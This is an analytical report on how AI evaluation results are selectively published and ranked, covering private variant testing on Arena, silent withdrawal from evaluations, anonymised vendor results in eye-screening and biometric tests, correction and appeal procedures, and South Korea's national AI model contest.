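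| Variants tested | m | Overstatement if τ = 0 | Overstatement if τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 15.9 |

Printing a confidence interval next to the score doesn't solve this. With σ at 10, the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 20 points either side of the score. For a single test, that interval misses the true value one time in twenty, but for the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, it lies entirely above the true value about half the time.

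Alder could remove the effect of luck by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the second score. That score would still include the 14 points of real improvement.

The top score on a leaderboard, like the winning score in a large contest, is usually slightly too high even when developers withhold nothing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a correction, which in one example lowers a score by 0.9 percentage points to 78.3 per cent. But a correction based on the listed models will be too small if a developer has withheld 26 others.

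### Private tests on Arena

The best-documented case comes from Arena, a leaderboard formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on the same kind of scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek. A model that leads another by 20 points wins only about 53 per cent of the votes between them, but the scores are so close together that 20 points can move a model up several places.

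Developers can also put unreleased models on the site under code names, see the scores privately and decide what to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice using data on about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 votes from random match-ups on the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta.

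A model can be wrong about who made it, so these counts are approximate. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers only to "one provider". In its reply, Arena disputed many of the paper's claims, but not the figure of 27. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this.

They also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which seems to be left over from an earlier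 draft.)

Arena replied that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would fade to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes the gain from luck with the gain from finding a variant that really is better. Arena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

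If measurement error in the simulation has a standard deviation of 10 points, and choosing the best of 20 variants raises the score by 50, the variants' true scores must have a standard deviation of about 25. By the formula, only 7 points of that gain are overstatement, and the other 43 reflect a real difference in performance.

Arena's figure of 11 is also believable. For evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the standard error of a score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 after 3,000 votes. Multiplying this by 2.25, the value of m for 50 variants, gives 14. But at the time, Arena could list a privately tested model after 2,000 votes, when the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would still be rated about 16 points too high.

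The overlap between the intervals doesn't refute the experiment with identical copies. Chance would often produce a 17-point gap, and a developer that can keep the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from it.

Even real gains on Arena help the public only if its voters want roughly what other users want. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

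Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data mixtures containing different shares of Arena conversations. Raising that share from none to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a set of difficult Arena questions. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 66.5 to 65.9. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training on voters' own questions would probably still help to some extent. Private testing also gives developers more of those questions. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts more than tripled.

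The two sides also disagree about whether access to private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic groups and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Even if every developer had an equal right to test variants, companies that can afford to train 27 of them would still have an advantage.

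### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of private variants. They also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested. Arena has changed its rules several times since, but has not adopted any of these proposals.

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had privately tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. A developer could avoid the mark by testing only ten variants. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any released model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

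Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) also covers models scored shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the tested model available to Arena for 30 days. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it, a rule that would have caught the Llama 4 substitution.

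Arena's rules in force in October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants privately, with no fixed limit. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during a test. If the developer doesn't, Arena shares the result privately and removes the model from the site. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Readers can therefore tell from the "preliminary" tag that a private test took place, but not whether the developer tested one variant or 27.

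Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score. After 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the error to about 7 points, and counting only the new votes would eliminate it. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason. Counting only new votes for every privately tested model would remove the error even if the number of variants were unknown.

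Outsiders have also lost a promised way to check the rankings. In May 2025 Arena said it would publish all the votes behind its public rankings from that July, but its current policy promises only "a fraction of the data".

### Silent withdrawal and bad news

A company can benefit from selective publication even if it has only one result to withhold. Suppose an evaluator scores the safety practices of six companies at 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 out of 100. Each company can quietly withdraw after seeing its score, as companies could in METR's Frontier Risk Report. If the three lowest-scoring companies withdraw, readers see an average of 80, although the average for all six is 65. Better measurement would not help, because every score in this example is already correct.

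In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made the now well-known economic argument that withholding results should not work, because buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as bad news. Suppose readers know the six scores and that every company has received one, but not which company got which. If all six stay silent, readers will assume that each is average, at 65. The companies with 90, 80 and 70 can do better by publishing. Readers then know that the silent companies average 50, so the company with 60 publishes too. The last two average 45, so the company with 50 publishes, and readers can work out that the remaining company scored 40.

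The argument fails if readers don't know who took the test. Suppose there are 24 companies, and only those six had an assessment. The other 18 are silent because they have nothing to publish, and they also average 65. If the companies with 40, 50 and 60 keep quiet, the average for all 21 silent companies is

(18 × 65 + 40 + 50 + 60) / 21 ≈ 63.

A company that scored 60 now looks slightly better by withholding its score, and one that scored 40 looks much better. Only companies that scored 70 or more gain by publishing. Even readers as sceptical as Grossman and Milgrom assume cannot identify the three companies that hid a result.

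Evaluators' own secrecy can make withheld results harder to detect. METR's rule against confirming that it has no access to a model also keeps readers from finding out whether a company that reports no result is hiding one.

A company may have an innocent reason for withholding a test result. The evaluator may have used the wrong settings, or the report may describe a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet. But a company with a bad score can give the same reasons, so readers who know that a test took place still can't tell why the company withheld the result.

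### What published results leave out

Complete reports are rare, which makes missing results less suspicious. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, so a reader who sees one favourable number usually has no second measurement to compare it with.

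Most results also lacked the information needed to repeat the test, with 96.5 per cent missing at least one basic setting, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For 180 combinations that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators gave an average of 16.6 per cent of these settings, while the developers gave none.

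The median benchmark had information for only three of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues checked, or 10.7 per cent. None had a link to a plan registered before the test, perhaps partly because the databases used in the study may not collect such links. Some missing settings may also appear in papers that the databases didn't capture. The study could count only the gaps in published results, so it can't measure how many results went unpublished.

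Longer reports have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various parts of the evaluation. The average score for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15, with 17 of the 20 reports scoring zero. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead readers if the report on it is selective.

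*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default. Its minimum list includes the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The list doesn't yet include the number of variants tested or tests abandoned, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish only the best result from 27 variants.

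### Remedies and their costs

Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, so that others can notice when results are not published. AI evaluators could likewise register each evaluation, naming the model, the tasks, the scoring method and the expected date of the report. If no report followed, readers would know that one was missing and could infer, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, that the results were probably unfavorable. Registration would also stop an evaluator or developer from choosing the most flattering scoring method after seeing the results.

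Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The register could show a code name at first and name the developer when the model came out or after a year, whichever was sooner. The evaluator could publish a hash of the full entry, as Cruz and Aji propose for their sealed exam, so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Developers would still have to accept that tests of abandoned models would eventually become public. Some would probably do more testing in-house, and outside evaluators would lose some early access to models.

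Publishing the number of variants is much easier. Arena already knows how many code names each developer has used, and readers could use the number to estimate how much a score is overstated. The number would show how much a developer had experimented, which might be embarrassing but would rarely be a valuable secret. Defining a variant would take some care, since two versions might differ only in the instructions they receive.

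Limiting how many variants a developer can test would reduce the problem. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, a maximum of three at a time, which would cut the overstatement for equal variants from 20 points to 8.5. But a developer could test nine batches of three, so the limit would have to cover all the variants tested for a launch, as they also recommend. A limit would burden developers more than disclosure does, because they would lose a cheap way to find out which version people prefer.

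Arena has a commercial reason to avoid annoying developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June from evaluations it sells to developers and other businesses. These customers pay for what they use, so they can easily stop. But Arena can test any public model without permission, and developers want to rank high on its leaderboard. Arena could probably publish the number of model variants developers test without losing many of them as customers.

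Evaluators could address silent withdrawal most directly by naming every company they invited and saying which ones refused or left. This would probably also deter more companies than any other remedy. A company unsure of its result might refuse at the start, when it could blame security or bad timing, rather than risk a public exit later. Some refusals are justified, since any small evaluator could demand access to a secret model and then list the company as uncooperative. The list should therefore include the terms the evaluator offered and the reason the company gave.

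As with minimum terms for access, such lists would work best if all members of the AI Evaluator Forum published them. A reasonable first step would be to name only the companies that leave after seeing their results, since those departures are the most likely to hide poor results.

A fixed publication date prevents a developer from holding back a bad score until a better model has replaced the old one. For a released model, as under ARC Prize's 30-day rule, the developer risks little more than bad publicity around launch. For an unreleased model, a deadline counted from the end of the test could reveal the product months before launch, unless the report used a code name. Readers would still need a public register to know that a report was late.

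Nobody has measured how many developers each of these rules would drive away. Cruz and Aji suggest attracting developers to their exam with awards and an official result the developers can cite. This should help recruitment, but it would appeal most to developers who expect to do well, and they already have a good reason to publish.

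## Publishing results with names, ranks, replies and corrections

An evaluator that publishes every result still has to decide which developers to name. It can name all of them, give each one an alias such as "algorithm A", or name only the best performers. Aliases may persuade more companies to take part, but a score is of little use to buyers if they don't know whose product it describes.

### Seven algorithms for screening eyes

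Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Several companies sell AI programs that examine photographs of the eye and decide whether a patient needs to see a specialist. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven of these programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent its software on a computer that stayed offline, and the researchers erased it afterwards.

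The programs flagged between 51.0 and 85.9 per cent of diseased cases (their sensitivity), taking the hospitals' original grades as correct. Specialists then regraded the images from 735 screening visits. Among these, the hospitals' own graders had missed no cases of the most advanced form of the disease, but algorithm A missed 25.6 per cent. The published figures are consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43, so the true rate could be between about 15 and 40 per cent. Even 15 per cent would be alarming, because the disease can blind people.

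All seven programs had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. A hospital that used one of them could not tell from the paper whether it had bought algorithm A.

The researchers had agreed to the aliases in advance to encourage companies to join, but only 5 of the 23 companies they invited took part. They published all 23 names and said which five had completed the study: AirDoc, Eyenuk, OphtAI, Retina-AI Health and Retmarker. Google and Microsoft were among the other 18. The aliases therefore hid only which score belonged to which company, and no company could drop out unnoticed. Using aliases added at most five participants, if no company would have joined under its own name.

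### The biometric rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security has used aliases for companies since 2018 in its biometric technology rallies, which test systems that recognise faces, irises and fingerprints. The aliases are meant to encourage companies to take risks, according to FedScoop's *At DHS's Biometric Technology Rally, fresh faces for hungry hardware*. In 2019, for example, Idemia brought a slightly awkward mock-up of a station that scanned both faces and fingerprints.

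Companies also get performance data for free. A rally costs the department between several hundred thousand dollars and $1 million, and a company would otherwise have to commission its own study. The free data probably explains some of the turnout, along with the aliases.

Publishing the results under aliases withheld valuable information from buyers. After the 2019 event, a speaker from SAIC, a contractor that supports the rallies, said that a buyer who combined a camera system with a matching program without further testing might have only a 12 per cent chance of success, Defense Daily reported. The goal was to identify 99 per cent of the volunteers correctly. The department knew which combinations had met that goal, but buyers could not identify them from the published results.

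The 2025 rally included a test of seven systems that check identity documents. One rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. It was therefore more likely to accept a fake document than a genuine one. A bank that relied on this system and the bank's customers would want to know about this result.

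Aliases can also carry over into later research. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), a study of commercial face recognition, reused images from the 2018 rally. It calls the algorithms "face1" to "face5" because of the organisers' agreements with the companies, so a buyer worried about racial bias can't look up a particular product.

### When winners name themselves

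A company that does well in a rally can reveal its alias. NEC and Gemalto had the two highest scores in 2018 under the names "Crestone" and "Castle", according to DSIAC's *Pushing for Better Biometric Algorithms* (2018). After the 2022 rally, Paravision announced that it was "Miami" and Corsight that it was "Tioga". NEC claimed top rankings but would not give its alias, so readers could not check the claim. Pangiam did not give its alias either, but Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* concluded from the results Pangiam described that it was almost certainly "Mill".

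In practice, the public learns the names of some of the best performers and almost no others. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode and Microblink identified themselves as participants in the 2025 document test, and that they were the only two of the seven companies to meet the department's goals in two categories. In a test of matching selfies to identity documents, five of 16 systems met every goal, but Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* names only two of them, Shufti and Paravision.

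The other three had not done badly, so a company's silence doesn't prove that it did. It may not have entered. Grossman and Milgrom's argument that buyers should treat silence as bad news works poorly here because the department, unlike Lee and colleagues, doesn't publish a full list of entrants.

An evaluator could make this official by naming every developer that met a cutoff. Readers would at least know that the evaluator had confirmed the claims. But if the cutoff were an error rate of 1 per cent, a product at 0.9 per cent would get publicity while one at 1.1 per cent would look the same as the worst entrant. This is fine for awarding prizes but doesn't help a buyer who wants to know which products to avoid.

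Aliases are reasonable for prototypes, since prototypes are not yet on sale and a public failure might discourage a company from trying something new. Aliases are much harder to defend for products on sale, especially medical ones. As a compromise, an evaluator could give companies a set period to correct a fault before publishing their names.

### Three models with overlapping scores

When an evaluator names the models in its results, readers tend to look first at the ranks. A rank doesn't show how far apart two models are or how much of the gap could be due to chance.

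Suppose Heron and two competitors, Kestrel and Plover, take the same 500-question test. If a model gets a share p of the questions right, its 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 500),

or about four percentage points either way.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Plain rank | Range of ranks | Tied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 68% | 63.9–72.1% | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |
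| Plover | 64% | 59.8–68.2% | 2 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Heron | 60% | 55.7–64.3% | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |

All three intervals overlap, but that doesn't make the models equal. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between Kestrel and Heron is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.030,

or three points. A gap of more than about six points is therefore unlikely to be chance. Kestrel is eight points ahead of Heron, so it is clearly better. Plover is only four points from each of the others, so its place is uncertain.

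To find the range of ranks, the evaluator counts how many models are clearly better or worse than each one. No model is clearly better than Kestrel and one is clearly worse, so Kestrel could be first or second. Plover could hold any rank. A tied rank shows only the best place a model could hold, so Kestrel and Plover share first. Tied ranks are easier to print, but the range is more informative because it shows that Plover could also be last. On a leaderboard with dozens of models, the evaluator should also require a bigger gap, because with so many comparisons some gaps will exceed six points by luck.

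The evaluator can often do better by comparing the models question by question. Kestrel got 20 more questions right than Plover. Suppose Kestrel alone was right on 40 questions and Plover alone on 20. If the models were equally good, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 15 questions, so Kestrel is probably better. If those numbers had been 80 and 60, chance could easily explain the same lead. Lee and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison to test the algorithms against human graders.

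The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the differences they care about. Without a paired comparison, a test would need about 2,200 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true four-point gap between two models like Kestrel and Plover.

Published confidence intervals can be wrong. Lee and colleagues give algorithm G a sensitivity of 80.47 per cent on the regraded visits, with a 95 per cent interval of 79.00 to 81.93. That range matches one standard error either side of the estimate, calculated from all 735 visits. A 95 per cent interval should extend about two standard errors either side, and it should be calculated only from the visits with disease or unreadable images, because sensitivity depends only on those. The paper's percentages suggest there were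 343 such visits, which would make the correct interval about 76 to 85. The paired tests don't depend on these intervals, but a reader who used the intervals to compare two algorithms would be too confident about which was better.

The order can also depend on the measure. Algorithm A had the highest specificity, correctly clearing 90 per cent of healthy eyes, but it missed a quarter of the most advanced cases. To publish a single ranking, an evaluator would have to decide how many unnecessary appointments to accept to avoid one missed case, and a hospital may want to decide that for itself.

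### The right of reply

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic project, has one of the best-documented procedures for letting companies contest a result before publication. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the size of their training data, and publishes each score under the company's name.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) approached 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the index's third edition, published in December 2025. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, down from 14 the year before. The team wrote reports on another six from public information, because it considered companies such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI too important to leave out. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

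Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. The team then sent all 13 companies, including those that had not submitted a report, their draft scores with a reason for each.

Companies had one week for an initial response, and many then argued their case in emails and video calls. On average, they clarified or corrected information on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, for a final score of 66. Before release, the team sent each company its finished report for a last check. It also sent them the public materials a few days early as a courtesy.

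A gain of nearly ten points is large when the final average was 40.69, but a company can earn a point on this index by disclosing something new in its reply, so the gain doesn't mean that the drafts were full of mistakes. A developer that replies to a capability test can point out a wrong setting, but its reply doesn't improve the model.

The process also favours companies with time to argue. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. This is partly fair in an index of openness, but it would be a serious problem in a capability ranking if the evaluator corrected errors only for developers with enough staff to find them. An evaluator that accepts one developer's objection to a setting should check whether the same setting lowered other developers' scores.

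The Index's turnout also casts some doubt on the case for aliases. Lee and colleagues also approached 23 companies and recruited five with a promise of anonymity, while the Index recruited seven without one. Providing software for a medical test is a much bigger request than filling in a report, so this comparison doesn't show that aliases are useless. But anonymity did not persuade most companies to take part, and the Index could score some companies that did not take part because its evidence was public.

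The Index team rules on objections to its own scores, which works reasonably well when the question is whether a company has published a document. When a dispute depends on judgment, the evaluator should also publish the developer's unresolved objection beside the result.

### Errata

SecureBio promises to publish errata when it finds errors in its reports, and also when it changes its opinion. The second promise is unusual, and it is useful because experts may later interpret the same biological test results differently. SecureBio doesn't state in its principles who decides whether a complaint deserves an erratum, so presumably it decides itself. It sends developers an advance copy of each report so that they can identify confidential information, but they cannot have a finding removed for being unfavourable.

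Correcting one model's score can change the ranks of other models whose scores were right. Suppose the evaluator finds that it cut Heron's answers short, and correcting this raises Heron's score from 60 to 65 per cent. Plover drops from second to third in the plain ranking, although its score is still 64. Its range of ranks stays at 1–3. The evaluator should keep the old score visible with a date and an explanation, because people will already have copied it into articles and sales presentations.

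### Badges, investigations and exclusion

An evaluator that finds cheating should do more than correct the result. ARC Prize Foundation lets the makers of verified systems display its badge, but only beside verified scores, and they may change only its size. The badge makes the score more valuable in advertising, so the maker has more to lose if ARC Prize later removes the result.

If ARC Prize has reason to believe that someone has manipulated a result or targeted its hidden tasks, it investigates. Its board consults the academic panel and makes a recommendation. ARC Prize can then remove the score, announce publicly that it was invalid, and bar the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary. It promises to be open about the outcome.

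The policy doesn't mention an appeal, or a right for the accused to see the evidence and respond. It also doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be. ARC Prize would therefore be the accuser, the investigator and the judge in a case about its own test. (In MLPerf, by contrast, the accused company can vote on the objection.)

Removing a score should require less evidence than excluding a developer. If test answers have leaked into a model's training data, the score is unreliable even if the developer didn't know, so the evaluator can withdraw it without blaming anyone. To exclude the developer, the evaluator should have evidence of deliberate cheating, such as code that copies hidden tasks. A gap between public and hidden scores would not be enough, since systems developed without cheating often exceed ARC Prize's three-point limit by chance.

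Before imposing a long ban, the evaluator should show the developer all the evidence except the hidden questions and let it reply. Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. ARC Prize's academic panel would be a natural choice if it didn't already advise the board, so another evaluator or an academic from outside the panel could hear the appeal instead. The process would take a few weeks, during which ARC Prize could mark the score as disputed.

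### Naming people

For most results the organisation's name is enough. A company's model is the work of many people, and a customer deciding whether to buy it doesn't need to know who trained it. Naming individuals makes sense when they enter a contest themselves, since there may be no organisation to name and they usually want the credit. ARC Prize gives a person, J. Berman, and a company, Poetiq, as examples of submitters. People who publicly vouch for a score, as Matt Shumer did for Reflection 70B, can also expect reports to name them if the score turns out to be wrong.

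Penalties need more caution. When the organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, excluded Baidu in 2015, it was easier for them to establish that its team had broken the submission rules than to establish who inside the company was responsible. An evaluator sees the submissions and perhaps the code, but rarely a manager's instructions. If it names the engineer whose account sent the entries, it may blame someone who was acting on orders, and the accusation could stay with that person for years.

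An evaluator should name an employee as a cheat only if it has good evidence that the person knowingly broke the rules. It should first hear the person's side separately from the employer's, because the company may have an interest in blaming a junior employee. Even then, there should be a practical reason to publish the name, such as a risk that the person will enter other contests under a new team name. Otherwise the evaluator can name the company and tell the person privately that they can't take part again.

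## What public rankings do to companies and to the people who build models

A bad public result can drive customers and investment away from a company, give its managers a reason to break up the team that built the model, and lead to people losing their jobs. It is usually hard to tell how much the result contributed, because a company whose model does badly in a test often has other troubles at the same time, and outsiders see only that the shares fell or that a researcher left.

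### South Korea's national AI contest

In 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT started a contest to develop a Korean AI model that could compete with the best American and Chinese ones. The ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud (part of the internet company Naver), SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. After each round it eliminates teams and gives the others more computing power.

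The teams had to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, publicly accused Upstage of breaking this rule by deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which control the scale of signals inside the network.

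That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose it is a cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of numbers, on which identical lists score 1. If the entries in both lists average 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the similarity will be about

1 / (1 + s²).

When s is 0.18, this comes to 0.97, even though the lists share only their average. LayerNorm values usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive, so two separately trained models could easily look this similar.

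Upstage held a public verification session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. This was much better evidence, because a model trained from scratch produces nonsense at first and improves gradually, while a copy is competent from the beginning. According to Digital Today, Upstage also said that its published code for running the model used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, as the licence allowed, and that it had updated its licence notice to cite the source accurately. Digital Today also reports that Ko apologised after the session for the confusion the public accusation had caused.

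Upstage stayed in the contest, so the accusation seems to have done it little lasting harm. It was lucky to have complete records and two weeks before the results. An equally innocent team that had lost its early training logs might have been unable to prove its innocence.

### Naver's elimination and its share price

The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside experts and 25 for trials by 49 professional users. LG AI Research won with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7.

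Naver was eliminated for breaking the originality rule. It had used open-source encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. Their licences allowed this, but the ministry said Naver should have reset the encoders' weights and retrained them on its own data. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account. The ministry allowed ten days for objections, but Naver accepted the decision.

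Naver's shares fell roughly 5 per cent in the two trading days to 16 January, the day after the announcement. They stood at 259,500 won just before the result, according to the SK Securities report *굳건히 축적한 역량의 결실* (남, 2026). *AI leaders Naver, Kakao struggle despite KOSPI's record-breaking rally* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by the close on 16 January their gain for the year had shrunk to just over 1 per cent. Since they had ended 2025 at 242,500 won (IBK Securities, 2025), that implies a closing price of about 245,000 or 246,000 won.

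South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, rose 1.6 per cent on 15 January (Business Recorder, *South Korean shares log record close*, 2026) and 0.9 per cent on 16 January (The Financial News, *Only 160 Points Away From the ‘Dream’ 5,000 Mark*, 2026). Naver therefore did about eight percentage points worse than the index over the two days. If its shares normally moved 2 per cent a day relative to the market, a typical two-day gap would be √2 × 2, or 2.8 points, so a gap of eight would be unusual.

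The elimination probably caused much of the fall in Naver's shares. Analysts quoted in *The Korea Times* thought so too, saying that investors had lost enthusiasm for Naver and Kakao, another internet company, after both declined to re-enter the contest. But Naver's shares had gained 7 per cent in the first two weeks of January, and some of the fall may have come from investors giving up hopes they had only just formed. Kakao's shares fell 4.7 per cent between the start of the year and 16 January, although it had no model in the January test. Investors may simply have preferred chipmakers to internet companies that month.

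SK Telecom, which advanced to the second round, shows how easily a share price can mislead. Its shares rose 14 per cent in the first three weeks of the year. The Asia Business Daily's *Up 14% This Month, SK Telecom Leads Telecom Rally* (2026) credits both the contest and a possible stock-market listing by Anthropic, in which SK Telecom had invested $100 million in 2023. The newspaper put that stake at about 3 trillion won, or 23 per cent of SK Telecom's market value. This implies that the company was worth about 13 trillion won, of which the rise had added about 1.6 trillion. If investors had previously valued the stake at 1.4 trillion won, revaluing it at 3 trillion would explain the entire rise.

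None of this measures lost sales. The Investor reports that Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told investors the elimination had not affected the company's AI business and did not reflect its technological competitiveness. A chief executive has reason to say this, but The Korea Times (2026) reports that in September the same ministry chose a Naver-led group over one led by SK Telecom to build a cybersecurity model. A trade press article, 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, also describes the eliminated companies as expanding their work in fields such as defence, shipbuilding and robotics.

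Upstage, which survived the government's contest, received 560 billion won (about $370 million) from the Korea National Growth Fund. The same government backs the fund, so the money can't be treated as the market's response to a good ranking. A former justice minister called combining selection and funding a serious conflict of interest, according to The Korea Times.

The ministry offered a vacant place in the second round to the eliminated teams and other companies, but Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all declined. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that many in the industry thought the benefits of trying again were small compared with the risks. A second public failure would presumably have hurt more than the first, so a contest that embarrasses the losing teams may discourage some of its best entrants from taking part.

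### Motif and the second round

A startup called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three teams, although Motif's model had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis's index. Its score of 47 was also the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026).

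The ministry did not publish the teams' individual totals that day. Two days later it named the leader in each category, and on 27 August it released the full scores. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* that Motif had asked for the full release and the other teams had agreed.

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
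| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, mainly because of the marks from professional users and, for the first time, a panel of the public. For Motif to overtake LG, benchmarks would have had to count for about 55 per cent of the total instead of 40, with the other two parts shrinking in proportion. The ministry says it discussed the scoring with the teams several times beforehand and nobody objected to the final version, so Motif had little ground to call the result unfair.

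Losing had a direct financial cost. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that each surviving team will get 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost about 40 billion won (roughly $26 million) per team to rent. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) reports that two of the three teams are due to be chosen as the final winners in early 2027. The ministry is also considering whether to concentrate its money on a single large model, so even a team that keeps passing can't count on the support.

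Motif evidently thought the full table would help it, even though the table ranked it last. Customers can learn more from the table than from the announcement of 18 August alone. Those who want the strongest model on standard tests can see that Motif had it, and those who want a finished product can see why the ministry preferred the others.

### Llama 4 and Meta's AI team

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. Meta had customised this version to please voters and had tested many private variants on the site before the launch. The public could download only the ordinary version.

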